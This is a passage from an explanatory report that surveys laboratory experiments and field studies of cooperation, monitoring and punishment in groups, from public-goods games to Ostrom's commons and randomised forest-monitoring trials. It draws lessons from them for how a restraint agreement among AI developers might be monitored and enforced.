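The table shows the average share of tokens that players contributed in two such experiments. The first is by Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994). Nosenzo and colleagues reanalysed its results alongside their own.

| Return per head | Isaac, Walker and Williams | Nosenzo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 18% in groups of 4; 26% in groups of 10; 44% in groups of 40; 40% in groups of 100 | 11% in groups of 4; 23% in groups of 8 |
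| 0.75 | 43% in groups of 4; 44% in groups of 10; 39% in groups of 40; 38% in groups of 100 | 72% in pairs; 55% in groups of 3; 65% in groups of 4; 49% in groups of 8 |

With the low return, larger groups contributed more in both experiments. With the high return, group size made no significant difference in the first experiment and reduced contributions in the second. Nosenzo and colleagues traced these opposite results to different stages of the game. With the low return, players in groups of eight contributed more from the first round, 52% compared with 40% in groups of four. With the high return, groups of all sizes started between 71% and 77%, but contributions then fell faster in the larger ones. Larger benefits made people more willing to start cooperating, but cooperation was harder to keep up in larger groups.

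In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, by contrast, the total benefit of cooperating is the same for every group size. With the neutral table, a player who cooperates gives up 4 points and adds 8 to the other players' combined payoff. The partner in a pair receives all 8 points, while each of the other eight players in a group of nine receives 1.

An AI agreement could resemble either game. If each developer that holds back removes a fixed amount of danger for everyone, its restraint benefits each person as much in a large industry as in a small one. If the same total danger is instead split among more developers, each one's restraint achieves less. The results of Gan's racing model also depended on this assumption.

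Public-goods experiments are a weaker guide to whether threats can sustain an agreement. In most of them, players know which round is the last; the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues had ten rounds. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing in the last round and, reasoning backwards, nothing in any earlier round. Contributions in these games are therefore better evidence of generosity, or of confusion about the game, than of effective deterrence.

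### Strangers who meet at random

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, kept the population fixed and varied the size of the groups that played together, which were redrawn at random each round. They proved that cooperation is easier to sustain in larger groups when players are sufficiently patient and use the contagion strategy described earlier, responding to any defection by defecting from then on.

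Larger groups have an advantage in sustaining cooperation because more people learn of a defection right away, so a potential cheat faces retaliation sooner. If twelve people meet in pairs, one defection initially affects one other person. If they meet in sixes, it affects five, and if all twelve meet together, everyone sees it at once. Duffy and Xie kept the payoff from full cooperation the same at every group size, so this advantage does not come from the growing benefits that help large groups in public-goods games.

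In Duffy and Xie's experiment, each participant first played with robots that the participant knew followed the contagion strategy. Participants cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs, as the theory predicts. When Duffy and Xie replaced the robots with people, cooperation fell significantly. The payoffs were the same, but participants could no longer be sure how the other players would respond, so Duffy and Xie also attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty.

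Earlier experiments with only human players had already shown that cooperation among strangers is fragile. Duffy and Ochs (2009) found that players in fixed pairs developed a habit of cooperation as they gained experience, but anonymous players who changed partners at random did not. Camera and Casari (2009) found that strangers cooperated much more often when they could monitor one another's choices. These results favour a single agreement among AI developers, with all members seeing the same evidence, over separate deals between pairs of companies, because news of a breach would spread slowly across separate deals.

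### From students to AI developers

The students in Düsseldorf earned between €10 and €18, and those in Pittsburgh about $19. Such small stakes are only a limited problem, because multiplying every payoff by a billion leaves g, l and the required confidence unchanged. The results also don't seem to depend on student psychology, since Boczoń and colleagues report that pricing algorithms in a companion study reproduced them for both pairs and larger groups.

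The games themselves differ more seriously from an AI race. A player who cheats in the laboratory gains a few dollars at most and starts again with a new group minutes later. Players cannot gain a permanent lead, and their mistakes harm no one outside the room. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a company would hold back when a breakout could end the competition in its favour. Each student also decides alone, whereas a company's choice to hold back may depend on its board, investors, staff and government.

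In other ways, cooperation is harder in the laboratory than in the real world. Most participants were anonymous, could not talk, and could respond to a defection only by ceasing to cooperate with the whole group. AI developers know who their rivals are and can negotiate with them. Six companies signed the White House accord, and laboratory groups of six did badly when they could not communicate. But the companies could talk to each other, and the experiments with messages suggest that this could matter more than whether a group has three members or six.

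However, two advantages of the laboratory may be hard to reproduce. Pairs and groups of three needed several games to learn to cooperate, while developers may get only one serious attempt at a pause. After the groups of four had talked, they learned at the end of every round, without error, whether anybody had broken their promise, whereas developers would usually find out later and less reliably.

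## Laboratory experiments on noisy monitoring and punishment

Other experimenters have made players' information about one another unreliable, mostly in two-player games, where the effects of noise aren't mixed up with those of group size.

### Pairs who see each other imperfectly

Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 students at New York University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. One version had perfect monitoring. The other two gave a separate signal about each player that was right 90% of the time. The signal was public in one version and seen only by the partner in the other. All three versions had the same average payoffs. The temptation to cheat was modest (g = l = 0.36), so with perfect monitoring a 26% chance of another round (δ = 0.26) would have been enough for cooperation.

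| | Perfect | Public | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation in the first round (last four games) | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds (last four games) | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
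| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Noise did not reduce cooperation, even with private signals, and players cooperated significantly more with public signals than with perfect monitoring. Pairs with private signals also stayed fairly well coordinated, with both players choosing the same action 66% of the time, compared with 72% under perfect monitoring.

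They managed this by changing how they punished. A lenient player does not punish a single bad signal, and a forgiving player returns to cooperation after punishing. Neither habit matters much when players see each other's actions perfectly, because a cooperating partner never appears to have defected. When public signals are wrong 10% of the time, two cooperating players see at least one bad signal in about one round in five. If both defected permanently after the first bad signal, their average payoff would be only 0.37, on the scale where full cooperation is 1.

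With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy, used by an estimated 20% of players, was to keep a running count of signals. The player starts at zero, adds one for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad one, keeping the count between −2 and 2, and cooperates unless it is negative. This rule works like an informal version of Matsushima's review phases, and nobody seems to have used it under perfect monitoring. Another 10% defected for good, but only after three bad signals in a row. But an estimated 27% of players always defected with private signals, compared with 31% under perfect monitoring.

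These players did not follow the equilibrium described earlier, in which each player randomises to keep the other indifferent. With private signals, that equilibrium requires players to cooperate about 37 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one, but the actual gap averaged about 30. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, compared high and low accuracy directly. Many of their players used a generous form of tit-for-tat, but those with inaccurate signals did not tend to retaliate more than those with accurate ones, although the equilibrium requires it. People cooperate without the exact randomisation that makes these equilibria look fragile in theory, so it may matter little in practice.

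### How much noise cooperation survives

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer sometimes reverse a player's choice. The partner saw the resulting move but not whether the player had intended it, much as other developers might see that one had exceeded a compute limit but not that it had miscounted. The game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player, players cooperated 78% of the time with no reversals, 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

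At the higher error rate, Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the benefit of cooperating. Players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time in the three versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium. As theory predicts, they cooperated much less, 32% of the time, in the fourth version, where it could not. In that version, cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the player, so g was 2. Without errors, a δ of two thirds would have been enough to sustain cooperation, and the players had 7/8, so errors alone made cooperation unsustainable.

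Where cooperation was sustainable, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with only 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt once and defected only after two or three bad moves. The successful strategies involved waiting before retaliating, and players who always defected earned less than cooperative ones.

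A developer that knew its rivals would overlook one bad report might cheat whenever it had a clean record. Some players in the laboratory tried to exploit lenient partners. Leniency suits breaches that benefit the cheat only after many periods, because evidence builds up in the meantime. It would be dangerous where a single secret training run could produce a decisive lead.

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, got a less encouraging result. Both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they cooperated, much like the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. Cooperation fell as noise increased across five levels, from a noiseless signal to no signal at all. With little noise, players cooperated more as they gained experience, although they never reached the theoretical maximum. With a lot of noise, cooperation declined with experience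 until players cooperated no more than in a game played only once.

The signal in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment could not show which player had defected, while the other two experiments gave separate information about each player. This may explain why a small amount of noise did harm only in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, though the games differed in other ways. People also have to work out what a signal means. In Evans and Sesmero's *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, players had to infer their partner's action from payoffs that varied at random. They cooperated less than players with fixed payoffs, apparently because they often misread what their partner had done.

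*Private monitoring revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) compared public and private signals at several payoff levels and found that public signals made players more likely to cooperate only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefits. This fits the earlier experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, in which cooperating gave the partner 3.8 times what it cost and the overall difference between public and private signals was not statistically significant. Giving up a possible lead in AI is a large sacrifice, so public signals would probably help developers cooperate.

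Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) tested public signals that always matched when both players took the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In principle, players can then sustain cooperation by looking for mismatches. Comparing the test scores of two AI developers can similarly reveal more than either score alone, if a new technique raises both. But such comparisons may be hard to use. Bao and colleagues cite experiments in other settings which suggest that people struggle to draw correct inferences from correlated information.

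### Talking once or talking regularly

In Boczoń and colleagues' groups of four, where feedback was accurate, one conversation before the game was enough to produce high cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, tested whether one conversation is still enough when feedback is noisy. In Konstanz, 458 people played in pairs with perfect, public or private monitoring, and the noisy signals were right 90% of the time. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before each later round. The temptation to defect was stronger than in Aoyagi and colleagues' game (g = 1, l = 2), and the chance of another round was 80%.

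Without communication, players cooperated little under any of the three kinds of monitoring. A chat at the start greatly increased first-round cooperation under all three. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds after one chat | 10 points | 31 points | 35 points |
| Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds with a chat before every round | none | 8 points | less than 1 point |

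Regular chats made players more tolerant of bad signals. Among players with private signals, those who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time without communication, 59% after one chat, and 73% with regular chats. Many also told their partner truthfully what signal they had received, so that both players had this evidence. Pairs who were both defecting rarely returned to cooperation unless they could talk.

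A restraint agreement with noisy monitoring therefore seems to need a standing forum where the parties can explain suspicious evidence, as well as the original negotiations. But the experiment involved only pairs, and larger groups would have more misunderstandings to clear up at each meeting.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In all these games, a player could punish only by ceasing to cooperate. Other experiments let players pay to fine particular members of their group. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight share a resource that they could overuse. Without communication or fines, the groups earned about a fifth of the maximum possible gain. One conversation raised this to more than half, although nobody could enforce a promise. Fines without communication reduced overuse, but the fines and the fees for imposing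 them exceeded the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum after fines and fees.

Those players saw one another's decisions accurately. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni added errors to what players saw. People were very willing to punish even when the information about others' contributions was worthless. With more than a trivial amount of noise, punishment did not produce high contributions, and groups that could punish ended up with less than groups that could not.

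*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) studied whether groups eventually learn to punish well. Groups of three played 50 rounds, and a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing not to have contributed. Giving players a standard power to fine lowered net earnings, even in the long run. With a power to impose much harsher fines, groups earned roughly as much as they would have without fines, because the gains from greater cooperation only just covered the cost of punishing.

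A simple calculation suggests these losses were avoidable. Suppose full compliance is worth 10 per round to each member, cheating also gains a member 10, and punishers spend 1 for every 3 they impose in fines. Reports flag 90% of cheats but also 10% of honest members. The smallest fine that deters cheating is then 12.5. Fining honest members by mistake costs the group about 1.7 per member per round, including what the punishers spend, which is well below the benefit of 10. Punishment would lose more than it gained only if reports flagged more than about 39% of honest members. If the group would get half the benefit without punishment, that limit falls to about 25%.

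An error rate of 10% is well below both limits. The groups in the experiments probably lost money because their members did not calibrate their punishments this way. Each member decided alone whom to fine and by how much, so the penalties were often too erratic to deter cheating but still expensive. An agreement could reduce the loss by fixing penalties in advance and giving the fines to the other members instead of destroying the money.

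People also punish more carefully if they can check the evidence. In *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas*, group members could pay for better information before deciding whether to punish. Most paid a modest price for perfect information, and almost nobody bought a cheaper partial improvement. Members who kept the noisy information punished little, and groups' earnings rose significantly. The right to demand an inspection before imposing a sanction could therefore be valuable even if parties used it only after a suspicious report.

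Groups can also reward members who appear to have contributed. *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* compared rewards from a central authority with rewards from fellow members. Central rewards generally produced the most cooperation, while rewards from fellow members were the most economically efficient. In an AI agreement, the reward could be access to chips or shared research.

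### Paying for a record of conduct

Good evidence about each party costs money, and everyone benefits from it no matter who pays. *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018) tested whether people would pay for such evidence and whether it would help them cooperate. Groups of four formed new anonymous pairs at random in every round. One member of each pair could give up 6 points so that the other gained 12. In one version, the recipient could pay 1 point to report what the giver had done, much as traders complained to the private judges of medieval fairs. In another, the giver could pay 1 point to see how the recipient had behaved in the past.

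Participants used both systems heavily, and the information was always accurate. Groups with monitoring still cooperated no more than groups without it, and those that built up a public record cooperated less. Cooperation was an equilibrium in every version, so Camera and Casari conclude that information alone did not resolve players' doubts about what the others would do. They suggest adding a means of enforcement.

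Kamei and Nesterov (2020) suspected that the cost of reporting had been the problem. In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, they used groups of eight, again with random pairs, and varied both the cost of a report and who received it.

| | Only the partner's next partner sees the report | All the partner's future partners see the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
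| Reporting is free | Strong cooperation | Strong cooperation |
| Reporting costs 1 point | Almost no effect | Strong positive effect, although reports were occasional |

A charge of 1 point stopped most people from reporting, even though mutual cooperation earned 25 points per round. A permanent record made up for this because the few reports accumulated. However, Camera and Casari's records also covered up to six past rounds and did not help, so storage cannot be the whole explanation. An AI agreement could avoid deterring reports by paying for monitoring from a common fund, so that no developer bears the cost of investigating a rival.

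Both experiments made false reports impossible. AI developers would sometimes have reason to accuse a competitor falsely or conceal what an ally had done. These results therefore apply more directly to an independent inspectorate than to a system in which companies report on one another.

### Punishing one member or everyone

No laboratory experiment appears to have tested Sugaya and Wolitzky's prediction that targeted sanctions keep working in large groups under conditions where collective punishment fails. The experiments with fines used small groups and did not compare the two types of sanction across group sizes. *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) came closer by studying collective incentives, but its players saw the group's total output exactly and individual contributions with noise. That favours collective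 punishment, which Sugaya and Wolitzky expect to fail when accidents affect the outcomes themselves.

Calculations using the numbers from Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment show why ordinary laboratory groups might miss the effect. Suppose g stays at 0.36 and everyone sees a separate report on each member that is right 90% of the time. Permanently excluding only the members with bad reports deters cheating if δ is at least 0.32, whatever the size of the group. If everyone instead defects for good once the number of bad reports reaches the most favourable threshold, δ must be at least 0.44 in a group of four, 0.61 in a group of eight, 0.72 in a group of sixteen and about 0.90 in a group of fifty.

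With the usual 90% chance of another round, either type of sanction could therefore sustain some cooperation in any group of fewer than about fifty. But a test could use groups of only eight if the chance of another round were 50%, because only targeted sanctions could work under those conditions. Experimenters would also have to let the groups talk, because otherwise strategic uncertainty might prevent cooperation under either type of sanction.

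## Field studies of shared forests, fisheries and water

For centuries, some farming communities have kept agreements to limit how much wood or water each household takes, with hundreds of members and only partial evidence of who took what. Laboratory groups, by contrast, last for minutes and rarely have more than ten members. Each farming household would gain by taking more than its share, but all of them would lose if everyone did. Researchers call a shared forest, fishery or aquifer a common-pool resource because many people can use it and each of them depletes it.

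### How three Japanese villages guarded a mountain

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the best-known study of these arrangements, compares communities that kept their shared resources productive with others that failed. One of its cases, based on research by Margaret McKean, concerns the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. For centuries, their households cut thatch, fodder, timber and firewood on mountain land they held in common.

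Each village limited what a household could take and when it could enter the mountain. Rights belonged to households, not individuals, so a large family got no extra share. Guards known as detectives patrolled on horseback in pairs, looking for anyone who entered out of season or took too much. In some villages the eligible men took turns at this job, so a guard might have cut wood there himself the year before.

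The detectives usually settled a first offence quietly by demanding a little cash and saké, which they kept. For a more serious offence they confiscated the harvest, tools and horse, and the offender had to pay the village a fine to get the equipment back. The village could ostracise or even banish someone who kept offending.

The penalties were also flexible. One year many households went up the mountain before the opening date to cut poles for their vegetables, because they thought the headman had set the date too late and they might lose the crop. They had broken the rule openly and for an understandable reason, and the matter ended with donations to the village school.

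Irrigators around Valencia in Spain had a more formal way of ending disputes. Farmers along each canal took water in turn, so the next farmer in line had a reason to watch the one before. Hired guards also patrolled. The elected heads of the canals met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral to hear complaints. The head of the canal where the dispute arose took no part while the others questioned the parties in public and decided on the spot. Farmers didn't need lawyers and rarely waited more than a week for a ruling.

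### Four of the design principles

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from such cases. Four of them bear directly on restraint among many parties.

The first principle concerns boundaries. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a later summary of the list, explains that the rules define both the resource and the households with rights to harvest it. A guard who knows who may enter can treat anyone else as a trespasser without measuring how much they took.

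The second is that monitors check both the resource's condition and its users' conduct, and answer at least partly to those users. Japanese detectives and Valencian farmers produced evidence about particular people, so their communities could use targeted sanctions. In theory, such sanctions keep working as a group grows.

The third principle is graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences. This fits the theory of noisy monitoring. Suppose a monthly check wrongly flags an honest member 2% of the time and catches a cheat half the time. Expelling members at the first flag would remove about 22% of honest members within a year. Expelling them only after three flags in a year would remove 0.15% of honest members and 98% of those who cheated every month.

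Graduated sanctions suit small, repeated breaches better than a single decisive one, because a member who needs to cheat only once would pay only a small fine. The leniency of players in laboratory experiments has the same limitation.

The fourth principle, for larger systems, is nested organisation, in which small groups police their own members and belong to larger bodies. One of Ostrom's examples is a federation of nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines. They share a dam of brush and stone that floods regularly destroy, and each association gets its own members to help rebuild it. Each association keeps track of its own farmers, so the federation only has to keep track of the nine associations.

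### Guards, fixed costs and group size

Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) studied forest councils in the Kumaon Himalaya in India, where villagers elect a council to manage a forest and the council often hires a guard. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, they argued that medium-sized groups are the most likely to pay for such third-party monitoring. A small village may be unable to afford even one guard. A large village can collect from more people, but more of them try to avoid paying.

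A calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a guard costs 1,200 a year, each household is asked for 60, and the share of households that don't pay rises by one percentage point for each household in the group. Twenty households could cover the cost if they all paid, but a fifth of them don't, so the group raises only 960. A group of 50 raises 1,500, and a group of 80 raises 960 again. Only groups of 28 to 72 households can afford the guard. If the guard cost 600, groups of 12 to 88 could afford it.

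The lower limit probably matters little for AI, because frontier developers could easily afford an inspectorate. The upper limit depends on whether members can avoid paying. A community could raise that limit by collecting the fee when it issues something members need, such as a harvesting permit.

Some other field studies have found that larger groups do better, some that they do worse, and some that size makes no difference. Amy Poteete and Ostrom (2004) examined this disagreement in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, drawing on a network of researchers who use common methods to study forests in many countries. They argued that findings differ because researchers define group size and collective action differently, the relationship between the two may be curved, and institutions can offset the difficulties that size creates. If collective action first rises with group size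 and then falls, a study of villages with 10 to 40 households could find that size helps, while a study of villages with 60 to 200 could find that it hurts.

They also noted that a group's size may result from its success, since people join groups that manage their forest well and leave those that don't. Large groups could then look effective even if their size contributed nothing.

### Forest monitoring in Wolong

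*Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) uses data that avoid part of this problem. The data come from the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, home to about 4,900 people and about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to guard the forest against illegal logging. It divided about 40,100 hectares among some 1,100 households, assigning each parcel to a group of one to sixteen households.

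Households could not choose their parcel or their group, so successful groups could not attract members. But assignment was not random. The reserve gave larger groups the more distant parcels and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues found that neither difference explained their results.

The study measured effort through a survey of 156 households and changes in forest cover with satellite maps of 151 parcels from 2001 and 2007. Effort peaked in groups of eight or nine, where each household spent about nine working days a year on monitoring. Forest cover grew most, by 15.8%, in parcels that nine households guarded. The fitted curve implies gains of about 9% with one household, 14% with five and slightly over 10% with sixteen. The curve remained statistically significant without the single-household parcels, and also without the two parcels with the largest groups.

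Yang and colleagues say that earlier studies, including Agrawal and Goyal's, claimed a curved relationship after plotting collective action against group size without controlling for other factors. The Wolong study controlled for factors including slope, wetness and the initial amount of forest. But it covered only one reserve, which had an unusually well-funded administration, and Yang and colleagues expect the best group size to differ elsewhere.

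They also tested why the curve bends, using 113 households in groups of two or more. Each additional household raised the chance that a member would do no monitoring by about 15%. But larger groups were also more likely to punish members who shirked, and groups with such penalties had about 52% less free riding. Their estimates imply that stronger enforcement offset a little over a third of the extra free riding from each added household. These estimates assume straight-line effects, so they don't explain why effort peaked at eight or nine, and the evidence for the cause of the peak is weaker than the evidence for the peak itself.

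Households with strong ties to local leaders also spent 54% less time monitoring. Yang and colleagues think this is because people avoided logging in the parcels of well-connected neighbours. Favouritism by enforcement staff seems less likely, because the reserve hires them from outside and the researchers knew of no case in which staff ignored illegal logging.

Wolong combines collective and targeted penalties, which theorists treat separately. If inspectors find illegal logging, every household in the group loses the same share of its payment. A group that reports the logger is exempt, and the reserve punishes the logger instead. The threat of collective punishment gives households a reason to supply the evidence for a targeted penalty. The reserve also pays cash to anyone who reports a violation, which removes the cost that discouraged reporting in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment.

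An AI agreement could use a similar rule for companies in the same country. All of them would lose some benefit if outside inspectors found a breach, unless one of them had reported it first. Companies would also need protection against false accusations by rivals.

Restraint can hold among more than nine parties, even though nine households was the best group size. The Wolong reserve restrained about 1,100 households by splitting the work among small groups and having one bureau evaluate them twice a year. Sixteen households may be too many to share one patrol efficiently, but the reserve can add another group of nine without enlarging the existing ones.

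### What surviving commons can and cannot prove

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that tested the design principles on other cases, and found the principles well supported overall. They also split three of the principles into two parts each. For example, they separated the boundaries of the user group from those of the resource, and monitoring of people, such as counting fishermen, from monitoring of the resource's condition, such as estimating how many fish remain.

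The ranking is somewhat different for fisheries. In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo compared 130 fisheries that governments and fishermen managed together. Strong leadership was most closely associated with success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, then social cohesion and protected areas. Enforcement mechanisms mattered less. Fisheries with at least eight favourable features did best, which Gutiérrez and colleagues attributed to overlapping safeguards, since one rule could still work when another failed.

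The low ranking of enforcement does not show that fishermen comply without it. Like the well-connected households in Wolong, communities with respected leaders and close ties may need few formal penalties. Others may introduce strict enforcement only because they already have a poaching problem, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is.

Studies of existing commons can also make an institution look more useful than it is. Suppose half of all communities have high trust and half have low trust. Among the high-trust communities, 80% set up monitoring and 80% preserve their forest. Among the low-trust ones, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that monitoring has no effect. A researcher would still find that 68% of monitored forests survived, compared with 32% of unmonitored ones. Studying only the surviving forests would be worse, because the researcher would find monitoring in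 most of them and have no failures to compare them with.

Ostrom included failures as well as successes, which helps with the second problem but not the first. Communities chose their own institutions, and whatever led them to choose monitoring may also have helped them in other ways. An experimenter can remove this bias by randomly choosing which communities get monitoring.

### Randomised trials in six countries

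Slough, Rubenson and colleagues ran a set of coordinated trials of community monitoring, published in 2021 as *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They compared 400 communities where governments or charities introduced monitoring with 347 others. The trials therefore tested whether monitoring works in places that had not set it up themselves.

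| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
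| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

According to Bhumi Purohit's research brief on the trials, the programmes trained and paid local monitors, who reported on the resource for at least a year. The researchers then relied on physical measurements where they could, such as satellite images of forest loss, pollutants in the water and the electricity used by wells. They also surveyed residents.

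In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter. Brazil did much worse. The local partners had a weaker presence there, and some communities couldn't use the equipment, which included water-level sensors.

Across the six sites, monitoring reduced use of the resource and made residents more satisfied and better informed, though Slough and colleagues call all these effects modest. Use fell most where overuse was most severe. Monitoring did not consistently change people's willingness to protect the resource. It raised willingness in Liberia and lowered it in Peru, which the researchers attribute to differences in existing institutions.

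The trials give much firmer evidence of cause and effect than the surviving commons do, but they show a much smaller effect than those cases might suggest. They added monitoring and published its results but did not create a complete system with boundaries, courts and graduated penalties. One year may also be too short for a community to adapt its rules to the new information. The trials therefore show that monitoring can help a little on its own, but not how much a full set of institutions could achieve.

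### When monitoring moves the damage

The Ugandan trial shows how monitoring can appear to work when it does not. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) studied 110 villages with legal rights to manage a forest. Most of Ostrom's other principles were already at least partly in place. The forests had boundaries, users helped to negotiate the rules, and the National Forest Authority could confiscate wood and fine or imprison offenders. Outsiders patrolled at least weekly in three quarters of the villages, but residents volunteered to monitor in only 8%.

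In the monitored villages, six residents walked set paths into the forest every month, looking for cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal production. They presented the results at a village meeting and put up a poster that people with little schooling could understand. By the end, 74% of respondents said somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28% in the other villages.

The programme had no detectable effect on overall forest use. Around the monitored paths, 0.2% of the forest disappeared, against 0.4% in comparable areas elsewhere. That saved about 450 square metres per village, although the result was statistically fragile. But an estimated 12,600 extra square metres per monitored village, 28 times the saving, disappeared from less closely watched forest nearby, much of it beside neighbouring villages that were not in the study.

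Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that villagers did at least some of the cutting elsewhere because they feared being caught. If discussion had persuaded them to use less wood, they would have had no reason to look for it in the next village's forest. A researcher who measured only the monitored paths would have reported that the programme halved deforestation.

Inspectors of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they visited only the data centres developers had declared. Compute use would fall there while a forbidden training run went ahead elsewhere. Eisenbarth suggested, in a statement from the University of Exeter, that monitoring might improve if it covered more ground or if villagers could not predict which parts of the forest were unwatched. Random audits are unpredictable in the same way, provided that auditors can go anywhere the damage might occur.

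Two other trials suggest that information is effective only when somebody has the power to act on it. In a companion experiment in Uganda, Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink sent villagers text messages about the forest rules. The messages made people think that sanctions were more likely, but did not systematically reduce forest use. In Ethiopia, Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, added outside monitoring to an existing community programme. They compared making leaders accountable to community members with making them accountable to the government, and the results favoured government oversight.

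### From villages to the world

Villagers have advantages that AI developers lack. They often share customs, live next to one another and harvest things that a passer-by can see. A household that steals firewood has to face its neighbours the next day, and a felled tree is harder to hide than work done on a server in another country.

In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) examined how much such differences matter for resources like the climate and for hazards from new technologies. He compared the local commons in Ostrom's research with global ones. AI development has features of both kinds.

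| | Local commons | Global commons | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A small number of developers near the frontier, with more behind them |
| Awareness of the damage | People deliberately harvest the resource | Damage is mostly an unintended by-product | Developers deliberately advance AI but disagree about the danger |
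| Who bears the cost | Mainly the users themselves | Largely people elsewhere and later generations | Developers and everybody else |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Very different | Similar within some countries, different between rival states |
| Learning from mistakes | Possible, because most resources recover within a lifetime | Limited, because some damage is permanent | Possible after small breaches, but perhaps not after a decisive or catastrophic one |

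Differences in interests and the chance of an irreversible mistake probably do more than the number of developers to make AI harder to govern than a village forest. A Japanese village had more households than there are frontier AI companies.

Stern concluded that most of the design principles apply at a global scale but need changes. He dropped the principle requiring clear boundaries, because nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere. That principle may still work for AI, since an agreement can define its boundary by who has enough compute to train a frontier model. The boundary would need regular revision as training became cheaper.

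Stern also changed the principle on monitoring. In a village, the users can watch one another because they suffer most of the damage from overuse. The largest users of a global resource often know the most about their own conduct, but they have a reason to under-report it, and most of the harm falls on others. He therefore wanted monitors who are independent of the users and accountable to everyone affected. For AI, this would rule out an inspectorate that answered only to the developers it inspected. An inspectorate would also need funding and data that those developers could not cut off.

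Nested organisation also needs care, because a local group may protect its own resource by shifting the damage to others, as the Ugandan villages may have done when tree cutting moved to neighbouring areas. Stern thought higher authorities should sometimes limit local freedom and should also give local bodies the knowledge they need. A national AI regulator could police its own developers effectively at home and still let them train forbidden models abroad.

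Stern added that governments should invest in science, bring scientists together with the people affected, and expect to revise the rules. These principles matter less in villages because they address cases where users may not know what to monitor. A herdsman can count cows, but AI developers and governments disagree about which measurements would reveal a dangerous model.

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic about the comparison, arguing that local and global problems are often similar in substance and have the same underlying logic despite their difference in scale. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. This argument shows why small cases are relevant, but it can't show that the same remedies will be strong enough in larger ones.

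### Companies, cities and water nobody can see

One of Ostrom's cases answers part of the objection about villagers. In the mid-twentieth century, several hundred parties, including cities, private water companies and industrial firms, were pumping groundwater from the West Basin near Los Angeles. They took out more than was naturally replaced, and seawater began to seep in. No party could see the water underground or tell from its own well how much the others were taking.

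Some of the producers went to court, which appointed an expert to determine how much each producer had been pumping. The parties then negotiated a cut. They were afraid of being the only ones to comply, so they used a minimum-participation clause, under which the interim agreement took effect only when the holders of 80% of the water rights had signed. A few producers never agreed, but the court eventually bound them anyway.

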